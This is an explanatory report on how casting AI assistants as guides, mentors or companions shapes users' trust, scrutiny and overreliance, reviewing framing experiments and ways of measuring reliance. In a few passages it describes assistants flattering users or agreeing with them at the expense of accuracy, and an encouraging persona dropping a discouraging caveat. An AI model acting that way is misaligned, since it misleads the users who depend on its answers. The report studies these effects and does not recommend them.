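# How Casting AI Assistants as Guides Affects Users' Trust and Overreliance

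## What it means to cast an assistant as a guide, and how overreliance is measured

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. Most current assistants run on large language models, which learned to produce text from very large collections of writing. The companies that build assistants decide whether to present them as tools, search services, colleagues, tutors, coaches or companions. Designers call the resulting character, with its name, role, tone and habits of speech, a persona. Users also help assign the role when they decide what sort of thing they are talking to.

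Guide casting means presenting the user as the main character and the assistant as their mentor, coach or guide. Assistants make mistakes, and a user who sees one as a mentor may believe more of its answers, check fewer of them, or let it make decisions they would otherwise have made themselves. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because people who follow good advice more often are usually better off.

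### The guide in stories and in marketing

The guide is a type of character much older than software. In the 1920s, the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp sorted fairy-tale characters into seven roles by what they do in the plot. The roles in his *Morphology of the Folktale* are villain, donor, helper, princess (together with her father), dispatcher, hero and false hero. The modern guide combines the donor and the helper. The donor tests the hero and then gives him something magical. The helper carries the hero to his destination, solves difficult tasks for him, rescues him from pursuit and puts the original misfortune right. Propp also says the helper shows the hero the way, and he names prophetic wisdom as one of the helper's most important attributes.

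Propp defined the roles only by what characters do. A witch who fights the hero and then flees, unintentionally showing him the way to the other world, counts as an unwilling helper. A ball of thread that leads the way is also a helper. The role therefore requires neither a mind nor good intentions, so a chatbot can fill it. In some tales the helper takes over the hero's part, as when grateful animals perform the tasks a witch set for Ivan.

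In these tales, the donor tests the hero, whose own functions are to set out on the search, respond to the donor's demands and marry. Checking whether the donor knows what she is talking about is not one of them. This pattern in plots does not establish how people behave with software, but it does indicate that someone who casts an assistant as a guide borrows a role in which the guide's knowledge goes unchecked.

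The American mythologist Joseph Campbell (2004) described the guide more warmly in *The Hero With A Thousand Faces*, first published in 1949. He placed a meeting with a protective figure near the start of the hero's journey and called the stage "Supernatural Aid". One of his examples is Spider Woman, who in a Navaho legend warns twin brothers about four dangerous places on the road to their father, the Sun, and gives them a feather charm and a formula to recite to their enemies. Campbell recommends that the hero be confident: "One has only to know and trust", and the guardians will appear. But he also wrote of the danger in following a guide whose workings one cannot see, and his examples of guides include Mephistopheles, the devil in Goethe's *Faust*. Christopher Vogler's *The Writer's Journey*, a screenwriting manual that adapts Campbell's ideas, calls the same stage "Meeting with the Mentor".

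Marketers then cast the customer as the hero. Donald Miller (2019), in *Your Brand is Not the Hero*, advises companies to stop telling their own story and become the guide in the customer's. In his seven-part formula, a character has a problem and meets a guide, who supplies a plan and calls the character to act, and the action ends in success or failure. The guide needs empathy with the hero's fears and the authority to help the hero win. Miller holds that characters in stories do not solve their own problems and that the hero is confused when the guide appears. His example is the American insurer Allstate, whose calm spokesman supplies the authority and whose "Value Plan" makes buying insurance seem easy. *The Customer is the Hero Persona Builder*, from Miller's company StoryBrand, likewise promises to help a business position its brand as the "trusted guide" in the customer's journey.

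As evidence, Miller reports that his own company's revenue tripled in the 18 months after it adopted the formula and doubled again in the next 12, and he adds reports from satisfied clients. He doesn't compare these companies with similar ones that used a different message. Even if the formula does increase sales, sales are the wrong outcome for this report, because customers can buy more without choosing better. The formula also has no step at which the customer checks the plan.

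An assistant fits this formula more closely than an insurance company does. An advertisement can only present the company as a guide, whereas an assistant can ask about the user's problem, respond with sympathy and write a plan within a minute.

### Where the casting happens

Some casting happens before the conversation begins, through a label or a description. An app's name, the text on its opening screen or a teacher's introduction can lead a student to expect a mentor. Describing the same system in different words or roles, without changing its behaviour, is called framing. Researchers can isolate the effect of framing by giving two groups identical answers under different labels and comparing what the groups do.

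An assistant can also be cast as a guide through its manner in conversation, for example by asking follow-up questions, offering encouragement and adopting the assured tone of an experienced coach. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that follow-up questions and expressions of empathy affect how competent and trustworthy a model seems, and that citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing make it resemble an expert. Over time, a warm manner may also encourage a parasocial relationship, a one-sided sense of closeness with a character. Manner is harder to study than a label because changing the tone tends to change the content too. A persona designed to encourage people may leave out a discouraging caveat, so the user gets different advice as well as a different voice.

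A storyline can also cast an assistant as a guide. A language course might present each exercise as a stage of a quest, or a career assistant might retell a user's setbacks as early chapters in which the hero has not yet found the way. The user then plays a character in the story as well as listening to a helper. This raises a concern specific to stories, narrative transportation, in which users become absorbed in events and may have less attention left for raising objections.

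Users also cast assistants in roles without prompting from a designer. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly young and mostly students. Of the 132 who gave a usable description of the chatbot's role, most described a tool or an assistant, while roughly 15 to 20% chose words such as mentor, tutor, advisor, teammate or friend. Some of those who used the warmer words added in the same description that one has to double-check, so a user can evidently call a chatbot a teammate and still check it.

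### Trust, reliance and the words around them

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, and much later work builds on this distinction. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the assistant will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the assistant's output or adopting its answer. The paper connects the two using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, because circumstances often prevent action. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

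Their examples came from transport and industry, and showed both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. The same gap between attitude and action could occur with a chatbot. A student who thinks little of it may still paste in its answer because an essay is due, and a nurse may look up a dose elsewhere despite thinking highly of the chatbot.

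Overreliance means following an assistant when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also use the word for handing over a task that one should have kept, but they agree that it refers to behavior rather than a feeling. They say it is typically unintentional, as when a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole despite knowing enough to reject it. The opposite failure, rejecting the assistant when it is right, is called underreliance.

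Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking an answer by looking for errors, opening sources or asking again. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of it in two large collections of real conversations. They had a language model sort 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations. In 28.7% of cases, the user either asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on. Actual scrutiny may well be higher, because the records do not include clicks on sources or searches in another window. The records also do not show whether a user who challenged an answer was right to do so.

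Deference goes further than reliance because it means putting the assistant's judgement above one's own, including on questions of value. A person can rely on an assistant to sort a spreadsheet without deferring to it, but someone who asks it whether to leave a marriage and accepts the answer against their own inclination has deferred. Authority projection is the stronger form of deference, in which a user treats the assistant's judgement as superior or final. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices and ethical judgements have no agreed benchmark for a correct answer, which makes overreliance harder to detect there and possibly more consequential. The measures below do not cover such cases.

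Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that it reinforces what people already believe and so discourages them from evaluating the assistant's answers. It also conflicts with the usual picture of a guide who leads and a user who follows, because a sycophantic assistant follows the user's existing views.

### How researchers count it

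In most experiments, a person answers alone, sees the assistant's answer, and then answers again. Researchers call this a judge-advisor design, with the human as judge and the assistant as advisor. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names four possible outcomes. Someone who starts out right and receives wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). Someone who starts out wrong and receives right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance).

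Counts like these give two rates, the share of the assistant's wrong answers that people follow and the share of its right answers that they reject. Both should be as low as possible. Researchers use different denominators for these rates. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) include only cases where the person's first answer differed from the assistant's, and measure how often people switched to a wrong answer or refused a right one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from two AI systems, reports that the systems misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were right at first, and that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. Underreliance was the larger problem by these figures, and the study recommends that designers target it. But the 1.7% is an average over easy and hard situations, and the rate rose above 10%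 when both systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

The two-decision design can miss the effects of sycophancy. If a user starts with a wrong answer, the assistant agrees, and the user keeps it, none of the four outcomes applies, even though the assistant has helped to reinforce a mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* gives a limited view of this effect because its teams had two advisors. When one advisor confirmed a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%, meaning that most of these teams stayed with the advisor that agreed with them.

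An experimenter could instead show the assistant's answer from the start and count how often people give the same answer when it is wrong. This captures shared errors, but it can't show which ones the assistant caused, since some people would have made the same mistake unaided. A control group without an assistant helps estimate how many would have.

For numerical estimates researchers use a graded measure, weight on advice:

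weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, the assistant says 60,000, and the person settles on 55,000. The weight on advice is 15,000 / 20,000, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that they adopted it fully. (If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.) If the town actually has 58,000 inhabitants, the advice reduced the person's error from 18,000 to 3,000. If it has 42,000, the same advice increased the error from 2,000 to 13,000. The weight on advice is 0.75 in both cases because it measures only reliance. Measuring overreliance also requires the true figure.

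### Why more agreement is not always harm

The same point holds for yes/no questions. Suppose an assistant answers 100 of them and gets 80 right, and users agree with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Users score 72 points by accepting right answers. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves the right one, so they gain another 8 points from the 20 wrong answers, for a total of 80. Now suppose a designer recasts the assistant as a mentor, and this raises both rates of agreement by 5 percentage points.

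| Assistant's right answers | Users agree with right / wrong answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Users' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 90% / 60% | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| 80 of 100 | 95% / 65% | 76 | 7 | 83 |
| 40 of 100 | 90% / 60% | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| 40 of 100 | 95% / 65% | 38 | 21 | 59 |

With the better assistant, the new framing raises the score to 83, even though overreliance rises from 60% to 65%. With an assistant that is right on only 40 questions, the same change in behaviour lowers the score from 60 to 59. The effect on the score differs only because the second assistant is right less often.

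In general, if the assistant gives R right and W wrong answers, a framing changes the score by

R × (rise in agreement with right answers) − W × (rise in agreement with wrong answers)

When agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong answers rise by the same number of points, users gain as long as the assistant is right more than half the time. If it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, agreement with the wrong answers has to rise more than four times as much as agreement with the right ones before users lose. A framing could have that effect if it made users less careful mainly in the cases where they had been catching errors. For example, if it adds 5 points to agreement with right answers and 25 to agreement with wrong ones, the score falls from 80 to 79.

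The users in the first row of the table scored 80, the same score they would have got by copying every answer without reading it. They avoided 8 wrong answers by doubting the assistant but also rejected 8 right ones, so their independent judgement did not improve their score. Showing that a framing makes people more agreeable or more suspicious therefore does not prove that it harms or helps them.

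The score gives every question equal weight, though some usually matter more than others. Three extra points on trivia would not make up for one wrong answer about a drug interaction. Where a single error can do serious harm, the share of wrong answers that users follow deserves attention regardless of the total score.

### What a trust rating leaves out

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that people's ratings of how much they trust an AI do not indicate whether they rely on it appropriately. They also consider agreement with the AI insufficient as a measure, since a user who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well without distinguishing good advice from bad. The 22 studies they kept from 729 search results all measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance objectively. They excluded studies that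 recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

Users' trust ratings are related to whether they follow an assistant's advice. Srinivasan and Thomason had medical doctors diagnose 30 cases each with a simulated assistant and rate their trust in it after every case. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The experimenters did not assign the levels of trust, so other differences between those moments may explain part of these gaps. Because higher trust went with accepting more of both the correct and the wrong diagnoses, a rise in a doctor's trust does not by itself show whether the next patient would be better or worse off.

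Trust is even less closely linked to checking. In Pyae's survey, the correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), which is consistent with a weak linear relationship but not a strong one. Pyae measured each with a single question, and people may overstate how carefully they check, so the result is better evidence of what frequent users say than of what they do. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a high trust score indicates carelessness. People who rate a mentor persona as more trustworthy than a plain tool may follow more of its errors, follow more of its good advice, or check its answers just as much as they would the tool's.

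## How labels and descriptions change expectations of an assistant

A label like "coach" brings a familiar social role to mind, so users form expectations about what an assistant knows and how it will treat them before they try it. They then interpret its answers in light of those expectations. For example, a vague reply may seem tactful if the assistant is called a coach, but seem like a fault if it is called a search tool.

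Some of the research on these expectations uses the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth means good nature and sincerity, and competence means intelligence, responsibility and skill. A person can have one without the other, as a shrewd but cold executive does. The guide that Miller recommends to marketers, with empathy for the hero and the authority to help, would score high on both warmth and competence.

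Psychologists have two theories of how people judge an experience against their expectations. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so a flattering label should earn an assistant better ratings. According to contrast theory, they react to the gap between expectation and experience, so a flattering label should lower ratings when the assistant falls short. Assimilation may lead to overreliance, because users may find wisdom in an ordinary answer and overlook a mistake in it. Contrast should make the mistake more annoying, but it can protect only users who notice the mistake, which is often hard when the assistant is fluent.

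### Toddlers and travel professionals

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the two theories against each other. They had online workers rate how warm and competent a chatbot sounded under various metaphors, then picked one metaphor for each combination of high or low warmth and competence. A "trained professional travel assistant" sounded warm and competent, a "shrewd travel executive" sounded competent but cold, a "toddler" sounded warm but incompetent, and an "inexperienced teenager" sounded neither warm nor competent.

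In the main experiment, 140 people read that the bot they were about to use was modelled on one of these characters, or read no metaphor at all. They then planned a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by chatting with the bot until they had chosen a hotel and two flights. Five customer-support workers posed as the bot, a method known as a Wizard-of-Oz design. They typed replies in a neutral tone, using a fixed database of hotels and flights, and did not know which metaphor the traveller had read. The quality of the service was therefore the same, on average, under every label.

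The labels changed expectations in the way the stereotype content model predicts. People expected a more usable bot when the metaphor suggested competence than when it suggested incompetence, and they expected a warmer bot when the metaphor suggested warmth. After the conversation, however, they rated the bot with the more modest description higher. The figures below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

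| Metaphor | Expected usability | Usability after use | Intention to adopt | Desire to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low competence | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 | 4.39 |
| High competence | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 3.69 |

Competence descriptions therefore produced a contrast effect, in which people judged the assistant against what they had expected. Those who expected a toddler were more pleased with it than those who expected a professional. A second experiment, with 120 people, added a young student and a recent graduate between these two. Intention to adopt the assistant was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional, so most of the difference was between the toddler and the other three.

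Warmth had a different effect. Participants who had read a warm metaphor were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more words to it and stayed about four minutes longer. This partly supports assimilation, although participants afterwards rated the bot's warmth almost the same whether the metaphor was warm or cold.

People who read no metaphor for the bot expected a usability of 2.99, close to the 3.10 expected by those who read a metaphor that suggested competence. They already assumed the bot was capable, so flattering labels could raise expectations only slightly. Unflattering labels lowered them a good deal. A company that calls its assistant a mentor may likewise raise users' expectations less than it thinks.

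Khadpe and colleagues asked people what they thought of the service but did not count how often they followed bad advice, so these results do not show that humble labels make people more careful or that grand ones make them less careful. People had few chances to follow bad advice anyway, because the hidden workers apologised when a question went beyond their database. The groups were also small, with about 28 people per metaphor in the main experiment and 20 in the next.

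A company looking for new users still has good reason to present its assistant as a guide, because a humble label puts many people off trying the assistant, even though it pleases those who use it. In a third study, 80 people read only a description of the service and rated how likely they were to try it. The average was 2.95 for competent metaphors and 1.5 for incompetent ones, and the warm, competent professional scored highest at 3.35.

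### Beliefs that change the conversation

The hidden workers in the travel experiments kept their tone neutral whatever the customer wrote, and a count of word types found no significant differences in language between the metaphors. A language model's reply, by contrast, depends on the wording of the user's message, so a user who expects kindness and writes accordingly may receive a kinder answer.

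In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told participants that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them all talk to the same AI. People who perceived a caring motive also found the AI more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effects were stronger with a more sophisticated AI model.

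They also found signs of a feedback loop, in which the user and the AI reinforce the user's belief over a short time. Someone who believes the assistant cares might confide in it, get a sympathetic reply and take the sympathy as confirmation. A label that at first changes only the user's expectations can in this way change what the assistant writes. Experiments with fixed answers isolate the label's effect on the user but exclude this loop. When participants converse freely, the loop can occur, and the two effects are harder to separate.

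The comparison is partly between people who perceived a caring motive in the AI and people who did not, and participants could read about the motive without perceiving it. A sceptical participant may have dismissed the statement and distrusted the AI for the same reason. The measure of trustworthiness is also a rating, and people who rate an AI as more trustworthy do not necessarily take more of its advice.

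### Teacher or teaching assistant

Companies often give similar products different titles. In *When does the “assistant” heuristic work*, Yanit compares two mental-health chatbots with nearly identical functions, one marketed as a "coach" and the other as a "psychologist". Yanit gives a similar example from medicine, where one company sells a "medical assistant" and another an "AI Doctor". Earlier research suggested that a higher-status title is the better choice. In a study by Jeon, which Yanit cites, such a title made people more willing to buy what a customer-service AI recommended. Yet many companies choose "assistant", hoping it sounds helpful.

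Yanit ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read a short description of an AI service and rated their willingness to use it from 1 to 7. The descriptions differed only in the title.

| Task | Lower title | Higher title | Willingness, lower title | Willingness, higher title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday work tasks | Task assistant | Task manager | 5.14 | 5.46 |
| Tutoring | Teaching assistant | Teacher | 5.22 | 5.54 |
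| Improving a credit score | Credit assistant | Credit analyst | 5.02 | 4.63 |

People were more willing to use the AI with the higher title for everyday tasks and tutoring, but less willing for credit scores. Yanit attributes the reversal to how critical the task is, meaning how personal it is and how much harm a failure could do. When little is at stake, people can calmly consider what a title implies about expertise. "Manager" or "teacher" then makes the AI seem more humanlike and therefore more competent, so they are more willing to use it. When much is at stake, people feel vulnerable and look for an ally, which the word "assistant" suggests. A machine that outranks them in a field they don't understand also threatens their standing, and Yanit argues that they defend themselves by seeing it as less human. The ratings fit this account. People found the credit analyst less humanlike than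 the credit assistant, which made it seem less competent, and they also thought it riskier to use.

This explanation should be treated with caution, however, because each experiment changed the task and the titles together, so the reversal might be specific to credit analysts. In a separate test of the descriptions, people rated the criticality of tutoring at 4.98 and of credit advice at 5.44 on a seven-point scale, a modest difference to explain a reversal. In the credit description, the AI also "makes decisions" from what users tell it, while in the tutoring description it helps with courses and exams. People may dislike an analyst who makes decisions about their money. The differences found in the experiments are also small (between 0.3 and 0.4 points), and each is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. Varying the stakes of a single task while keeping the same pair of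 titles would be a better test of the explanation.

"Teacher" is the title here closest to "guide", and it raised people's willingness to use the service by about a third of a point, although nobody in the experiment tried it. This is evidence about attracting students, but little evidence about whether they would check the teacher's answers. Khadpe and colleagues mention earlier research on teaching software in which characters cast as motivators or mentors did more to strengthen students' belief in their own abilities than characters cast as experts. Students with more confidence in their abilities might well argue with the software more.

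### The roles people already have in mind

Users have ideas about AI before a company labels it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like", and collected nearly 12,000 answers. They sorted the answers into 20 groups, partly by computer and partly by hand. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant at 8%. Teachers, a group that included professors, coaches and mentors, made up 3%, and friends 2%. Both grew more common over the period, while comparisons with computers and search engines declined. One person in the teacher group explained that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer", an example of authority projection. Some of those who chose "assistant" added that it makes mistakes.

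To measure how far each metaphor treated AI as a person, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit in place of "AI":

score = log (probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

A score above zero means that a human pronoun fits the metaphor better than "it" does. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". The share of metaphors scoring above zero rose by 34% over the period. A measure of warmth, based on how close each metaphor is in meaning to lists of warm and cold words, rose by 41%, while a similar measure of competence fell by 8%. But the pronoun score depends on the noun as well as on what the person believes about AI. Someone who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that it explains things.

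Together, the metaphors and these scores accounted for about a fifth of the differences in people's trust in AI (r² = 0.21). Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and use of AI tools accounted for 12% on their own. The strongest predictors among the metaphors were "god" and "brain", which went with more trust, and "thief", which went with less. "Teacher" and "friend" were not among the strongest. Because people chose their own metaphors, trust may have come first, since someone who already relies heavily on a chatbot has more reason to compare it to a god.

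Giving people a story about AI can have very little effect on how much they trust it. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians read one of three texts. A human-centred narrative told the history of AI, a technical narrative described its performance on linguistic and cognitive tasks, and a control text gave a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships, and rated how much they would trust each system and whether they would follow it.

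The team had preregistered its prediction that the narratives would change trust. On a seven-point scale, willingness to comply with the systems averaged 4.51 after the technical narrative, 4.25 after the human-centred one and 4.30 after the tiramisu recipe, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Trust depended much more on what the system was for. People trusted AI most in insurance, less in medicine and least in relationships, and they trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate them.

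This is a weak test of guide casting, because a history of AI does not give any particular assistant a role in the reader's life. But it is evidence against the idea that any humanising story will raise trust. It also suggests that people start out trusting a relationship coach less than an insurance adviser, whatever the coach's makers call it.

### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of whether descriptions change reliance as well as belief, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos about language models, each less than five minutes long. The videos shared a narrator, a style and much of their script, but each had one section of its own.

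The machine video explained that a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The narrator asked viewers how they would continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", and showed that the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and picks from the most likely ones. The tool video listed uses, such as summarising text and preparing for interviews, and gave advice on writing requests. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The model appeared as a labelled box in the machine and tool videos and as a robot in the companion video.

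In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated from 1 to 7 how capable language models are of 40 mental activities, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose from 4.47 to 5.00 for cognitive capacities and from 1.62 to 2.15 for emotional ones. Ratings for bodily capacities barely changed, since hardly anyone thought language models get tired. The overall increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers did more than repeat what they had heard.

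Agreement with the statement "I trust the results from LLMs" was highest on average in the tool group (4.77) and lowest in the companion group (4.31), with the machine group and the group that saw no video in between. People who had just heard that a language model resembles a caring friend attributed more of a mind to it than people who had heard that it is useful, but they trusted its results less.

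One reason may be that a friend's sympathy is weak evidence that the friend is right. The companion video praised empathy and personal attention, while the tool video showed the model doing jobs well and explained how to get good results from it. The scripts' endings may have contributed too. The tool video ended by stressing how to obtain reliable information, and the companion video by stressing that people need to know when they can trust these systems. Companion-video viewers who were then asked about trust had just been reminded to be careful. The comparison therefore shows that a warmer description need not raise trust, but not that every companion label lowers it.

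In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and for each saw a response of about 100 words from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Each person saw two responses for each combination of right or wrong and consistent or inconsistent. Inconsistent responses contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that diving at Port Royal is possible and then that the authorities have banned it. The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which the person gave the same answer as Theta.

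| Video | Agreement with Theta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 71.5 to 80.5% |
| Machine | 75.1% | 69.6 to 79.9% |
| Tool | 74.4% | 68.9 to 79.3% |
| Companion | 76.6% | 71.3 to 81.1% |

The companion video again increased the mental capacities that people attributed to language models, but it had no detectable effect on how often they agreed with Theta. The highest and lowest groups were about two percentage points apart, a gap chance could easily produce. The study could have missed a real difference of a few points, and even a small rise in agreement would matter if it occurred mainly when Theta was wrong.

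Overall agreement does not show whether the companion video made people more likely to accept wrong answers. People agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong (79.7%) than when it was right (70.7%), perhaps because the questions involved misconceptions they already held. The researchers expected participants not to know the answers, so their main analysis did not test whether the videos affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently. The result is good evidence that a companion video does not make people more likely overall to agree with an assistant on factual questions, but weaker evidence about overreliance in the strict sense of accepting wrong answers.

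Contradictions did change behaviour, lowering agreement from 85.2% for consistent answers to 62.3% for inconsistent ones. The group that had watched the machine video accepted consistent answers about as often as participants overall (87.3%) but inconsistent ones less often (57.1%). They may have found it easier to believe that a model's sentences would contradict each other because they had just learned that it chooses likely words one after another.

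That looks like better scrutiny, although it could not be expected to improve anyone's score in this experiment, because Theta's inconsistent answers were right exactly as often as its consistent ones. The habit would help with an assistant that tends to contradict itself when it is wrong.

### Following a clever machine, and not following a feeling one

A description that makes an assistant seem more like a person can change several beliefs about it at once, and these beliefs may affect reliance differently. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguished beliefs about intelligence, which includes memory, planning and reasoning, from beliefs about experience, the capacity to feel things such as happiness, fear and guilt.

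In one study, 410 American adults rated ChatGPT on ten traits related to intelligence and ten related to experience, using a scale from 1 to 100. Intelligence averaged 59 and experience only 12. For each of 40 pairs of countries, the participants also judged which had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and decided whether to change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same test before, and it was right 62.5% of the time. When it contradicted the participants, they switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%, as one would expect, since the advice was about as accurate as their first answers.

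People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, but those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took its advice somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users treat knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, while an AI with emotions may strike them as volatile or biased.

Results for belief in consciousness were similar. A majority (57%) allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious, and those who attributed more consciousness to it said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). But they did not take more of its advice, and the correlation with switching was slightly negative (−0.10). Frequent users of social AI such as Replika also attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice.

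However, people's ratings of their trust in ChatGPT on the countries task had a correlation of 0.58 with how often they had switched. They gave these ratings at the end of the experiment, so some may have based them on what they remembered doing.

These findings may explain the results of the companion video, which raised cognitive and emotional ratings equally, by just over half a point each. If believing an assistant is intelligent makes people follow it more, and believing it has feelings makes them follow it less, the two effects could largely cancel out. But Colombatto and colleagues only observed a correlation between beliefs and behaviour, so another trait, such as enthusiasm for technology, could make a person both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and follow it.

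If the explanation is right, "mentor" could be a riskier label than "friend" on factual questions. A companion appeals mainly because it cares, whereas a mentor appeals because it is knowledgeable, so the mentor label might mostly make an assistant seem more intelligent, with little to offset that effect. However, none of these experiments compared how many wrong answers people followed under the two labels.

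### Why beliefs move more readily than reliance

Across these studies, labels and descriptions changed what people expected, how much of a mind they saw in the assistant and how they rated it. Effects on how people used its answers were harder to find. The clearest one followed the machine video and appeared only when the answers contained visible contradictions. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which a humanlike agent similarly affected reported trust more than trusting behaviour, which depended more on the quality of the advice.

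Part of the explanation may be that the framings were weak. A single title or a few minutes of video is little exposure compared with an app that calls itself a coach every day for a year. The videos changed beliefs in two separate samples nine months apart, but a modest change in belief can easily produce a change in behaviour that is too small to detect. The effect on reliance may therefore be small rather than zero. Suppose a label has a correlation of 0.2 with a belief, and the belief has a correlation of 0.3 with reliance. If the label affects reliance only through the belief, its correlation with reliance is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. An experimenter would need roughly 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that, over three times as many as took part in the study with Theta.

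The tasks probably mattered too. A friend or mentor can add little beyond the facts to questions about scuba diving or the population of Colombia, and users can compare the answer with what they already know. Someone asking whether to forgive a brother has fewer facts to check and may care a lot about whether the adviser seems wise and kind. Both teams acknowledge that their results might not apply to personal matters. Guidi and colleagues found low trust in AI for relationships, which might protect people from a persuasive persona or give the persona more room to increase their trust.

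Using an assistant can also weaken the effect of its label. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered Theta's questions before giving their ratings scored the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, against 5.83 for those who had not yet seen Theta. The tool group showed a similar drop. This resembles the contrast that Khadpe and colleagues found, in which experience overrode the description. But Theta contradicted itself in half of its answers, which an attentive reader could notice. In the countries task, the advice was wrong more than a third of the time, but participants were not told which answers were right, and they relied on the advice no less in the second half than in the first. Experience seems to correct the expectations set by a flattering label only when users can see the errors. An assistant that is usually right, and fluent when it is wrong,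 would give users far fewer chances to revise their first impression.

Ratings are also easier to influence than choices. Someone who has just heard a narrator call language models "social and intelligent beings" may rate the models' intelligence higher partly because the phrase is still in mind, and they give up nothing by doing so. Agreeing with a doubtful answer is harder because they have to set aside whatever they already believe about the question.

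In all of these explanations, a label affects reliance by changing what people believe about the assistant. A label could also affect reliance without changing those beliefs, for instance if calling an AI an employee changes who feels responsible for checking its work.

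## How an assigned role affects who checks the work

Someone who regards an AI assistant as a tool treats its output as part of their own work, which they have to verify before signing. Once the assistant has a name, a job title and a place in the team, its output and the responsibility for any errors seem more like another worker's. Similarly, people who find a wrong total in their own spreadsheet usually think they made a mistake, but if a junior colleague prepared it, they might blame the colleague, even though they sign the budget in both cases.

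In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Emma Wiles of Boston University says that people who start calling their spreadsheet Steve may at some point become convinced that Steve made the mistake. They can check its work less without trusting it more, because checking has come to seem like someone else's job. But nobody can discipline software or withhold its bonus. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap that results when people shift responsibility to something that cannot bear the consequences.

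### Three authors for the same budget

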